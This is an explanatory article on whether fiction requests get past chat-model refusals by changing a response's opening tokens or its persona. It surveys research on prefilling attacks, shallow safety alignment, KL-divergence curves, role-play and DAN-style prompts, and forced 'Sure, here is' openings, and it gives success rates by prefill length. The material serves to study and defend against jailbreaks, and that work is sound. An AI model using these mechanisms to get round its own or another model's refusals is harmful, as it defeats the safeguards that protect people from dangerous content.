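# Does a story get past a chat model's refusal by changing its first words or its character?

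## How a chat model refuses, and what a story request changes

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to hold a written conversation. It answers most messages but refuses some, such as requests for help with building a weapon, which usually get a short apology or a flat "I cannot help with that". Users noticed early on that the same request sometimes gets an answer when they present it as fiction, for instance as a scene in a thriller or a part for the model to play. Researchers call a prompt that gets round a refusal a jailbreak. Fiction is among the oldest and simplest jailbreaks, since it requires no programming and no access to the model's inner workings. Why it works is less obvious and depends on how a model produces text.

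### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. The first few tokens of a response amount to roughly a few words, as O'Regan (2025) explains in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*. To produce a response, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The name for this is autoregressive generation. In symbols, if *x* is the request and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the response, the model at step *t* supplies

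$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the probability of each possible next token given the request and the part of the response that already exists. In a longer conversation *x* also includes all the earlier turns, along with the system message, a standing instruction that the developer or operator places before the conversation. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

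The model draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can lead to different responses. It never deletes a token, so an early token affects the probabilities of every later one. After "I cannot", for example, the model is likely to continue with "help" rather than a list of ingredients.

The formula has no term for who wrote the earlier tokens, and this makes prefilling possible. In prefilling, someone other than the model fixes the first *k* tokens of the response, and the model continues from token *k* + 1 as if it had produced them itself. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the fixed opening as ŷ₁:ₖ and the next step as

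$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

Prefilling has innocent uses. *Create a Message*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the Sun. The developer prefills the response with "The best answer is (", so the model has little to do except supply a letter. Some of Anthropic's models now return an error if a response is prefilled. Models whose weights anyone can download don't have this protection, because whoever runs the model controls the text it continues. Prefilling appeals to researchers because it changes the first words of a response without changing the request.

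### Base models and aligned models

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, only to predict what comes next. To continue a news article, a recipe or an argument on a web forum well, the model has to keep track of what the people in the text want and how they talk. It has no settled habit of helping anyone, but a user can get rough help by giving it a transcript of a conversation between a user and an assistant and letting it fill in the assistant's next turn. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*).

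Further training makes the arrangement reliable. Marks and colleagues call the character whose turns a chat model learns to write "the Assistant", and they distinguish it from the network that writes it, as one would distinguish a character in a novel from the novelist. The further training usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample requests, including refusals of harmful requests, and the developer adjusts the model to make those responses more probable, token by token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces its own responses, a scoring system built on human preferences rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. An aligned model is one that has gone through such training and now assists users and refuses harmful requests. "Aligned" here describes the training and does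 not guarantee how the model will behave.

How much did the training change, and where in the response? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far two models' next-token probabilities differ. For an aligned model with probabilities *P* and a base model with probabilities *Q*, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

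where the sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of two tokens: "I", which would begin "I cannot", and "The", which would begin an answer. Suppose that after some harmful request the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "The" 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15.

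Now suppose that later in the response, the aligned model gives two other tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the base model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The same sum comes to about 0.02, so the two models' predictions are nearly the same at that point. Identical probabilities give exactly zero. Swapping *P* and *Q* can change the result, and in the first example it gives 1.36 instead of 1.15.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compute this quantity at each position of a response. They give the aligned model and its base model the same request and the same first *k* − 1 tokens of a fixed response, then compare their probabilities for token *k*. The resulting curve shows where in the response the training had an effect. A high value can reflect a change for better or worse.

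### Refusal openings, and how researchers count refusals

Aligned models refuse in very similar language. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent. Such stock first words are a refusal opening, which many papers call a refusal prefix.

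Newer models also tend to begin their refusals alike, often with the same token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by their first token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" begins the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers, which most often start with "The" (31.2 percent) or "To" (28.2 percent). Model refusals are also blunt. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds that, on average, 90 percent are explicit and only 3 percent put an explanation before the refusal, as a polite person might.

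Part of the uniformity probably comes from the training examples, which often pair a boilerplate refusal with a reason for it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) kept the reasons but replaced the boilerplate with 15 different phrasings, and the models trained this way became more willing to answer harmless requests that sound harmful. Models trained on the reasons alone were more willing still. So the opening words have their own effect in training, at least on needless refusals.

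A refusal does not always start with a refusal opening, however, because some responses begin by helping and decline afterwards. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) instructs human annotators to check responses that automatic judges have already classed as refusals and record whether the first clause signals compliance. On some current systems, a refusal can also involve none of the model's own words. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, separate safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content, can decline a request to that model, and the developer then receives a status code naming the policy area. The question of how the model's own response begins does not apply to such refusals.

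The distinction affects how researchers count refusals. A simple method is to look for stock phrases at the start of a response. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) uses a list that includes "sorry", "i cannot" and "it is not ethical". This method will miss a refusal that comes in the third paragraph, or one that a fictional character gives in his own words, so it is poorly suited to studying stories.

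The more common figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under a given condition. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge" for whatever decides which answers are harmful. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases or, often, another language model. Qi and colleagues use GPT-4 as the judge. They use the term "attack success rate" only when there is an attack, and call the same ratio the "harmfulness rate" for plain requests.

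Attack success rates from different papers may not measure the same thing, as Chouldechova and colleagues argue. One reason is that the number of attempts varies. Struppek and colleagues, for example, prepare five variants of each prefill and count a success if any of them works. If a single attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts on the same model succeeds about 41 percent of the time. Comparisons within one study, with one judge and one way of counting, are much safer.

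### Three ways to ask for fiction

Papers on jailbreaks tend to group all fictional jailbreaks together, but *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) separates role play, where the model acts as a particular individual, from fictional framing, where the request sits inside a story, joke or imagined scenario. Treating long role-play as a third category also helps, because the three differ in who is speaking and in how the response is likely to start.

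When a user asks for a story, the response is in a narrator's voice, and the characters speak inside quotation marks. The Assistant may first add a line such as "Here is a story about…", or the text may begin with a title or a scene. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* includes "It was a sunny Saturday morning" among its sample openings. Any dangerous detail would usually come later, in a character's speech or in the description of the character's actions.

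When a user asks the model to play a character in the first person, the character speaks directly to the user, without a narrator. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), which tests how well models portray villains, uses a typical prompt. It addresses the model as an expert actor, describes the character and the scene, and requires all output to stay in the character's persona and tone. Taken literally, that requirement rules out a preface from the Assistant, so the first words are a line of dialogue or a phrase that announces the role, such as "As a university representative,".

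In **a long role-play over many turns**, the model also speaks as a character, but the user's latest message may not tell it to play anyone. The fiction was set up in earlier turns, which are all part of *x*, and dozens of previous responses in the character's voice give the next one a pattern to follow. The model can still drop the character. Older Anthropic documentation gives a hypothetical example in which a user, fifty turns into a conversation with Claude as Sherlock Holmes, shows the detective a muddy shoe. In one version, the response breaks character and starts "As an AI assistant, I would be happy to analyze the image". In the other, the developer prefills "[Sherlock Holmes]", and the response starts "Ah, what have we here?" The example is an illustration for developers, not an experiment, but it shows that a turn can start in either the assistant's voice or the character's.

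Role-play is closely related to a story request, and there are good measurements of how far it lowers refusal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, gave four open models harmful requests from two public test sets, both plainly and inside four role-play settings. The models refused 41.0 to 99.4 percent of the plain requests, depending on the model and the test set. With role-play, the refusal rates averaged over the four settings were only 0 to 10.4 percent.

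These figures come from professional settings, such as military intelligence work or the analysis of a historical case. None was a story in the ordinary sense, so the figures don't show how large the drop would be for a bedtime tale or a crime novel. For three of the four models, the plain version also carried a short system message that the role-play version lacked, so the missing message could have contributed to the difference. In separate runs, Chowdhury and colleagues held the system message fixed, and adding the scenario to a set of task instructions still raised harmful answers by an average of 38.4 percentage points, an increase the system message can't explain.

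### The question

Suppose a model refuses a plain request for a dangerous procedure, but includes the procedure when asked for a story in which an old smuggler teaches it to his nephew. The story gives the same information that the plain request asked for, and a reader could do the same harm with it. But the response now opens with a description of a harbour instead of "I cannot", and it is in the voices of a narrator and a smuggler instead of the Assistant's. Because an ordinary story request changes both the first words and the character, the fact that such requests work doesn't show which change matters.

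According to the opening-token explanation, the story works because it leads the model to begin with something other than a refusal, and the response then tends to continue as it began. This explanation is based on shallow safety alignment, meaning safety training that changes the model's output probabilities mainly over the first few response tokens.

According to the persona explanation, safety training shapes a character, the Assistant, and a story gets past a refusal by moving the model from the Assistant to a character without the Assistant's scruples. This explanation draws on Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, the view that a language model learns to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them.

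## The evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens

The term "shallow safety alignment" comes from Qi and colleagues. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, split the definition into two conditions. The aligned model's predictions closely match the refusals in its training data up to some early position in the response, and closely match the base model's predictions beyond some later position. A model that meets both conditions will refuse nearly every plain request. But if a response gets past the early positions without a refusal, the model should continue it much as the base model would.

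Most of the original evidence comes from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each available in base and chat versions. The 330 test requests come from HEx-PHI, a public test set covering eleven kinds of harm.

### How far a refusal opening goes on its own

Qi and colleagues tested whether the stock phrases that open nearly all of the two chat models' refusals matter or are just a habit of style. They prefilled the corresponding base models' responses with a refusal opening and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

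| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A base model tends to continue a refusal that has been started for it because it has learned from ordinary writing that people who begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to supply what someone asked for. Longer openings probably work better because fewer compliant continuations fit them. "I apologize" could still be followed by "for the delay, here are the instructions".

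Without prefilling, the chat versions gave harmful responses to 0 percent (Llama) and 2.1 percent (Gemma) of the same requests, so the best openings bring a base model close to a chat model's level. In a June 2024 preprint, the team made a slightly stronger claim, that "I cannot fulfill" is enough to make a base model as safe as an aligned one. This is about right for Gemma, where the base model with that opening gave harmful responses to 2.7 percent of requests, against 2.1 percent for the chat model. It is too strong for Llama, where the rates were 5.4 and 0 percent.

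These figures imply that safety training could get most of its results by changing only how responses begin. Suppose training only made the Llama base model begin 99 percent of its responses to harmful requests with "I apologize, but I cannot". About 2.1 percent of those responses would be harmful. Even if all the other responses were harmful, the total would be 0.99 × 2.1 + 1 ≈ 3.1 percent, down from 68.6 percent. A developer who tested the model on plain requests would see a large improvement and might not suspect how little the training had changed the model.

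A later experiment applied the same idea to chat models under attack. In *One Trigger Token Is Enough*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the first few tokens of a model's refusals "safety trigger tokens". They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful queries. All of its refusals began with the token "I", and 96 percent began "I cannot fulfill". As a defence, the team recorded how often each token comes first in a given model's refusals, drew the first token of every new response from that distribution, and let the model generate the rest normally.

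Forcing one token made responses from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model that is easy to jailbreak, much less harmful on average. GPT-4 rated the responses for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The average fell from 4.88 to 1.08 for requests with an adversarial suffix, a string that an automated search finds and appends to the request. It fell from 3.84 to 1.14 for an attack that nests the request inside layers of imagined scenes. The effect was smaller for an attack that also rewrites the request, where the average fell from 3.40 to 2.10.

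The defence did little damage to ordinary use. On 800 everyday instructions, Vicuna's average quality score went from 4.03 to 3.91 out of 5, although every response now had to start with a token typical of refusals. A helpful answer can also begin with "I". The next token or two turn it into a refusal, and those must still depend on the request. Gu and colleagues suggest that models imitate learned safety behaviour without understanding safety. Their results don't establish that, since a model that continues "I" differently for harmful and harmless requests is responding to some difference between them.

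### Where the aligned and base models differ

The experiments with refusal openings show that training could have taken this shortcut. To find out whether it did, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model, token by token. Both models had to predict the same harmful text, so the researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions.

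For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. At the start of the answer, the chat model puts most of its probability on a refusal, unlike the base model. A few tokens into the harmful answer, the two models' predictions are much closer. The paper says that training used most of its "budget" of change on the opening.

If so, a chat model should seldom stop a harmful answer that has already begun. The team tested this by prefilling the first *k* tokens of the same harmful answers and letting the chat models continue. The share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50 percent. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reached 42.1 percent with five prefilled tokens, 51.5 percent with ten and 57.0 percent with forty. Most of the rise came with the first five tokens, as the divergence curve would suggest.

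I think two features of this experiment limit what it can prove — 

the choice of prefilled text, and the large share of responses that stayed harmless. The prefilled tokens came from harmful answers. They remove the refusal opening, but they also put the model in the middle of a response that is already complying, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A story request does only the first of these, at least at the beginning.

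Even after forty harmful tokens, the judge found 57 percent of Llama's continuations harmful and 43 percent harmless. The base model, with no prefilling, gave harmful responses 68.6 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because nobody prefilled the base model with the same tokens, but a chat model that behaved exactly like its base model after the opening would probably have scored higher than 57 percent. Some of the safety training therefore seems to affect tokens after the opening, which is why the word "mainly" in the definition matters.

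When Qi and colleagues undid Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its predictions for the first few tokens changed far more than those for later ones. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates of the model's weights, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

The team then repeated the attack with a modified training objective that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens and only weakly discourages later changes. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the attack had produced harmful answers to 88.9 percent of requests from Llama and 81.6 percent from Gemma. With the first five tokens protected, those rates fell to 4.6 and 1.9 percent. This is good evidence that protecting the opening is enough to keep a model refusing plain requests. It is weaker evidence about the role of later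 tokens, because a model that still opens with a refusal rarely goes on to answer the request.

### Why training would stop there

Write *h* for a harmful answer to the request *x*, *h*₁ for its first token and *h*₍>₁₎ for the rest. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make the answer unlikely by lowering either factor. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the first factor is 0 and the second is 1. The model never produces the harmful answer on its own, but always completes it if someone supplies the first token. In a less extreme case, the factors start at 0.5 and 0.02, so the answer has a probability of 0.01. Cutting the first factor to 0.00005 reduces that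 to one in a million, but the model still has a 0.02 probability of completing the answer if someone supplies the first token.

Harmful answers can begin with many different tokens, but training can suppress them all at once. The probabilities of all first tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of "I" to 0.98 leaves only 0.02 for the rest.

This explains why a shallow solution is available. Training doesn't go beyond it because of the examples it uses. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the refusals, and nobody naturally writes three sentences of instructions for a crime before declining to help. The model therefore practices refusing from the first token, but gets no practice at stopping after it has begun a harmful response.

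Reinforcement learning might seem to avoid the problem, because it uses responses that the model itself produces. In its simplest form, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where *R*(*y*) is the score of response *y* and θ stands for the model's weights. The average runs over the model's own responses, so a response that the model almost never gives has almost no influence. Suppose the model begins with something other than a refusal once in 10,000 responses to harmful requests. In 100,000 sampled responses, only about ten would reach the region where a harmful continuation could earn a penalty. The better the model gets at opening with a refusal, the less it learns about what to do otherwise.

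More training of the same kind doesn't seem to fix this. As a baseline for a different method, Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary refusals of harmful requests, mixed with everyday instructions. The resulting model still gave harmful answers in 75.3 percent of cases when 25 harmful tokens were prefilled, and in 84.3 percent when 100 were. Qi and colleagues made the same chat model far more resistant to prefilling by training it on safety recovery examples, in which a response begins harmfully and then turns to a refusal. The contrast suggests that the lack of such examples is a large part of the cause.

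Two accounts from 2026 look for a further cause in the training process. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, argue that safety training starts to change the model at every position but leaves the change incomplete at later ones. In their view, the training signal weakens along the response for two reasons. An early token depends on less preceding text, so the signal has a shorter path to travel. It also affects every later prediction, so it receives signal from all of them.

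This argument doesn't explain why the training signal would run out in safety training in particular. Base models learn from the same token-by-token objective, and they learn to predict text well far beyond the twentieth token. These models are also transformers, which apply the same weights and the same number of layers at every position. If position alone weakened the signal, it should have hampered the original training too, and safety recovery examples should work less well than they do.

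Lyu and colleagues use the term "autoregressive consistency" for a language model's tendency to extend whatever it has begun. Formally, for any small number ε there is a position *t*₍c₎ after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. So once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict how it continues.

In supervised training, the gradient that raises the correct next token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that token. The gradient is 0.95 for a token at 0.05 and 0.01 for a token at 0.99. In a refusal, the base model gives the opening "I" a low probability and most of the remaining tokens a high one, so nearly all the learning happens at the start. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs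 of responses to prefer one over the other. If the base model gives the late tokens probabilities close to 1, and the training steps are small enough, its predictions at those positions change little.

Lyu and colleagues tested how certain base models are in practice by measuring the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B give to the next token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. For both kinds of text, the probability rises sharply after the first positions and then levels off around 0.5 rather than near 1. The team acknowledges that this supports only a weaker version of their assumption.

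The difference matters because the proof uses √(2ε) as its bound on how far the probabilities can respond to a change in the scores. At a probability of 0.5, ε is 0.5 and the bound is 1, which holds for any next-token probabilities, so the theorem gives no information at the measured values.

A weaker argument still holds without near-certain predictions. Suppose that after "I cannot", half the refusals in the training data continue with "fulfill" and half with "help", and that the base model already predicts this even split. Each "fulfill" example raises the score of "fulfill" by 0.5 and each "help" example lowers it by 0.5, so over many examples the changes cancel. The net change depends on how closely the base model's predictions match the training data, and the experiments with prefilled refusal openings suggest that the match is fairly good.

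Even so, autoregressive consistency mostly explains why training has little effect on the later tokens of refusals. Prefilling attacks involve the later tokens of harmful answers, which ordinary supervised examples don't contain. The simpler explanation, that these examples are missing, mostly accounts for why training has little effect on those tokens.

### Objections to the divergence curve

A high KL divergence doesn't by itself mean a safer model, because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this in the conference version of their paper, so they don't rely on the divergence alone to show that their recovery training made a model safer. A low value can also mislead, because a small divergence deep in the answer could still reflect a modest but useful shift away from harmful tokens.

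Other measurements suggest that such a shift exists. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses at each position, so its results show the direction of the change. Averaged over three models, standard DPO produced a mean suppression of 3.3 at positions 20 to 100, and a staged form of training produced 9.0. The staged training reaches deeper, but standard DPO also has an effect well past the opening. DPO has an advantage here over supervised fine-tuning on refusals because its training pairs include the harmful response, including its later tokens.

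An experiment by Bach and colleagues points to the same conclusion, although they use it for a different purpose. They look for "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generates a response, they lower each such token's score in proportion to the gap between the two models. With four tokens prefilled, this cut the attack success rate from 47.5 to 0.2 percent.

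The method only exaggerates existing differences between the aligned and base models. If the two had matched after the fourth token, the attack would have succeeded as before. Safety training must therefore have changed the model at those later positions too, apparently steering it away from harmful answers. Bach and colleagues instead take the result as proof that safety training was incomplete. The responses might also be harmless partly because they are less coherent, since the intervention raises the divergence from between 0.5 and 1.8 to between 6 and 10. Scores on most standard benchmarks hardly changed, though these benchmarks don't involve prefilled harmful answers.

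The count of base-favored tokens is less informative. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so unless the two models' probabilities are identical, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the chat model does. Even a perfectly trained chat model would therefore have base-favored tokens. The most common ones are line breaks, brackets and a token that marks the end of the text. The comparison also pairs a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 chat model, which adds differences unrelated to safety.

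The count does help answer another objection, that the two models may differ less on later tokens simply because the preceding text already determines them. For example, if the base model gives the second half of a long word a probability of 0.98 and the chat model gives it 0.99, with the remainder on one other token, the divergence is about 0.003, and no plausible training would have made it large. As a text goes on, more of its tokens are this predictable, so the divergence would fall even if safety had nothing to do with it.

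The models also converge somewhat on harmless text, which is the natural control. The number of base-favored tokens in responses to harmless requests falls from about 30 at the first positions to about 25 after the fifteenth, compared with a fall from about 45 to 35 for harmful requests. Lyu and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues, who found earlier that the differences between aligned and base models shrink as a response gets longer. So part of the slope in the divergence curve probably comes from fine-tuning in general.

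The preceding text can't fully explain why ordinary safety training changes predictions so little at later tokens. When Qi and colleagues measured their recovery-trained model on the same harmful answers, it diverged from the base model much more at later tokens than the ordinary safety-trained model had. The preceding text was identical in both measurements, so training could have changed the later predictions, but ordinary safety training mostly hadn't.

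*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a case where the objection does apply. Its model assesses the request, states a decision, and then replies. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision, and then gradually vanishes. Overwriting the decision makes the reply safer or less safe, as one would expect if the reply depends on it. Yet the training made the reply more robust as well as the decision, so low divergence after the decision doesn't mean that the later text has no protection.

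Another objection is that the divergence compares only outputs, and a model's internal state might reflect that a response is harmful without this affecting the next token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports something close to this. In chat models, a special marker opens each assistant turn. When the experimenters inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful response, the model's refusal behaviour returned. The model's internal state at the inserted marker also separated harmful from harmless responses, more clearly as the response grew longer, although the two were still hard to tell apart from its state at the last ordinary token.

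This result counts against any claim that safety training taught the model nothing about harm beyond the opening. It fits the narrower claim about outputs quite well, because the marker starts a new turn, so the token after it is again a first token. The result also fits the persona explanation, because the marker indicates that the Assistant is about to speak.

### Newer models

Open models show little sign of progress against prefilling since Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models from an earlier generation. Bach and colleagues prefilled four chat models with complete harmful opening sequences. The attack succeeded 23.0 percent of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the oldest of the four, but 90.1 percent against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.9 percent against Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1 percent against Qwen-3-8B-Instruct, a 2025 model.

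The figure for Llama-2-7B-Chat is less than half the 57.0 percent that Qi and colleagues found with forty tokens. The two studies used different test requests and prefilled text, so their results don't contradict each other, but the gap shows how much such rates depend on the set-up. The ranking within one study is more reliable than any single rate.

Struppek and colleagues tested a much wider range of recent open models and also conclude that the weakness persists in the latest ones. They assume that most of the harmful answers were accurate, because the same models answer harmless questions well, but they didn't check. Their results confirm that prefilling still works, but not whether harm rises as steeply over the first five tokens as it did in Llama-2, because they leave a systematic study of prefill length to future work.

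The divergence curve has fewer replications. Bach and colleagues measured it in Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, where it starts at about 1.8 and falls to about 0.5 later in the first twenty positions. The shape is the same as in the older models, though 0.5 is still some way from zero.

Some kinds of training can change a model's behavior well past the first few tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model that reasons before it answers and rewards it for reasoning about safety. On safety-related data, the divergence from the base model stays high along the whole response, while on general data it stays very low. Divergence measures only the size of the change, so this alone doesn't prove that the model is safer throughout. It does show that concentrating the change in the first few tokens is a result of particular training methods and not a fixed property of language models.

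Outsiders can't draw the curve for the leading proprietary models, because it requires the next-token probabilities of both the aligned model and its base model, and developers generally don't release the base versions. Only the developers can measure whether these models' safety training is as shallow as that of the small open models.

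## How a story could get past the refusal opening

The opening-token explanation takes a finding about safety training and applies it to fiction. It rests on three separate claims:

1. Safety training changed the model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a response.
2. Those tokens largely decide whether the rest of the response is harmful.
3. A story request gets harmful content out of a model by changing those tokens.

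Qi and colleagues argue for the claims about training and the rest of the response, and use them to explain four kinds of attack. Prefilling supplies a harmful opening. An adversarial suffix makes an opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely. A third attack samples many responses under different randomness settings and keeps the most harmful one. Fine-tuning attacks change the model's weights and affect the opening most. Stories are not among the four, and Qi and colleagues say their explanation applies to some weaknesses, "though not universally for all vulnerabilities".

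Their nearest test of fiction used Jailbreak Chat, a set of prompts reflecting strategies that internet users share. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.0 percent of these prompts, but it did so in 57.0 percent of cases when forty harmful tokens were prefilled. The comparison is rough because the set doesn't consist only of fiction and the prefilling test used different requests. Still, a model can have shallow safety alignment and resist most of the jailbreaks that users write, so the claim about fiction needs its own evidence.

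Some researchers extend the idea to jailbreaks in general. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, write that the weakness after the first tokens is "exploited by nearly all recently proposed jailbreak attacks". They support this with evidence about prefilling, the position of refusals and the divergence curve, none of which involves a story. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, list several kinds of jailbreak, including harmful questions put as hypothetical scenarios, and connect them to the habit of placing refusals at the start of training answers. That is close to the claim about fiction, but they draw the connection without testing the mechanism.

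Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave a more specific explanation in *Jailbroken*, the earliest to cover role-play. They studied an attack in which the user asks the model to begin its answer with a given phrase of eager agreement. They suggest that this works in two steps. First, the model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions. Then the model carries on and answers, because a refusal after such a phrase would be very unusual in the text the base model learned from.

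Wei and colleagues also use the opening tokens to explain DAN, a widely shared role-play prompt that gives detailed instructions for playing a character and asks for responses that start with the character's name in brackets. A request for a thriller is harder to explain this way because it doesn't dictate any first words.

### The argument for an ordinary story

For an ordinary story, the argument goes like this:

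1. A story request makes a story opening likely.
2. A story opening is not a refusal.
3. After an opening that is not a refusal, the aligned model behaves much like its base model.
4. So harmful content follows.

Records of real use partly support the idea that people who ask for stories get stories. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) uses an automatic classifier to detect refusals of users' story prompts. Models refused only about 1.9 percent of prompts without explicit content, but about 23 percent of explicit ones. So asking for fiction doesn't guarantee a story opening when the content is objectionable, which is the case that matters here. A story could still help by making a refusal less likely, and most of the explicit prompts did get through. But the figures don't show how much the story form helped, because they only compare story prompts with each other. Explicit content also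 doesn't necessarily involve dangerous instructions.

The same study shows how much the outcome can vary for a single prompt. The average user who sent a sensitive prompt again after a refusal got past the refusal about 36 percent of the time. Users who retried both in a new conversation (28 percent) and in the old one (7 percent) succeeded more often in the new one. The old conversation contains a refusal that the model can repeat, which probably accounts for some of the difference. So it makes sense to treat the reply's opening as probabilistic, with odds that depend on everything the model has read so far.

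A story's opening is almost by definition not a refusal, but for the argument to work, it must also make a later refusal unlikely. Wei and colleagues found that not every opening does this. When they replaced the eager phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. "Hello!" doesn't commit the response to anything, and the same seems true of "The harbour was quiet".

Once a response has opened as a story in a narrator's voice, a refusal in the Assistant's usual words is less likely, because narrators in ordinary writing seldom break off to apologise and decline. The model can still write a harmless story, in which the smuggler keeps his method to himself or the scene ends before he explains it.

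Better evidence supports the comparison with the base model. Yuan and colleagues counted where refusal words appeared in responses to 800 prompts from six kinds of attack. Llama-3-8B-Instruct used refusal words in the first five tokens of 478 responses. Of the other 322, only 2 contained refusal words later. The 70B version produced 441 early refusals and 2 late ones.

Late refusals were rare in this count, but it doesn't show that the other responses were harmful or that a base model would have written them. Late refusals are more common in some settings. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models tend to finish a harmful sentence before refusing. When Yuan and colleagues gave a Llama-3-70B base model ordinary safety training, about 20 percent of the refusal words in its safe responses came after the start of the response.

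The other support for this premise is the divergence curve, which Qi and colleagues measured on direct answers to plain requests, not on stories. The premise could plausibly hold for stories too, because the training data probably contains even fewer stories that break off into a refusal than direct answers that do.

Even if the aligned model does behave like its base model, it will write harmful content only if the base model would have. Characters in published thrillers often make bombs and poisons, but the text almost never includes a usable method. A model that imitated published fiction closely would often leave the method out too. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) includes a story by GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model, in which an uncle teaches a boy that the loudest child controls the playground. The story opens with a title and a scene, not a refusal. The paper's commentary judges it safe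 because it conveys the uncle's harmful outlook through allegory and contrast without endorsing violence. This single example shows that a story can open without a refusal and still be harmless, but not how often that happens.

If the user asks for a story with exact quantities and steps, those details are much more likely to appear. The model includes them because it follows instructions well, and much of that ability comes from the training that turned a base model into an assistant. This fits Wei and colleagues' account, in which instruction-following competes with safety, better than the idea that the model reverts to its base version. An aligned model could even be less safe than its base model here, if it is better at doing what the user asked.

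### The two steps in numbers

Fiction can raise the chance of harm at the opening step, the continuation step or both. Let *N* mean that the response begins with something other than a refusal, and *H* that it contains harmful content. For any request *x*,

$$P(H \mid x) = P(N \mid x)\,P(H \mid N, x) + P(\text{not } N \mid x)\,P(H \mid \text{not } N, x).$$

If responses that open with a refusal always stay safe, the last term is zero and the formula becomes

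$$P(H \mid x) = P(N \mid x) \times P(H \mid N, x).$$

The first factor is the opening step and the second is the continuation step. Unlike the earlier product, which applied to one particular harmful answer, this formula covers all non-refusal openings at once.

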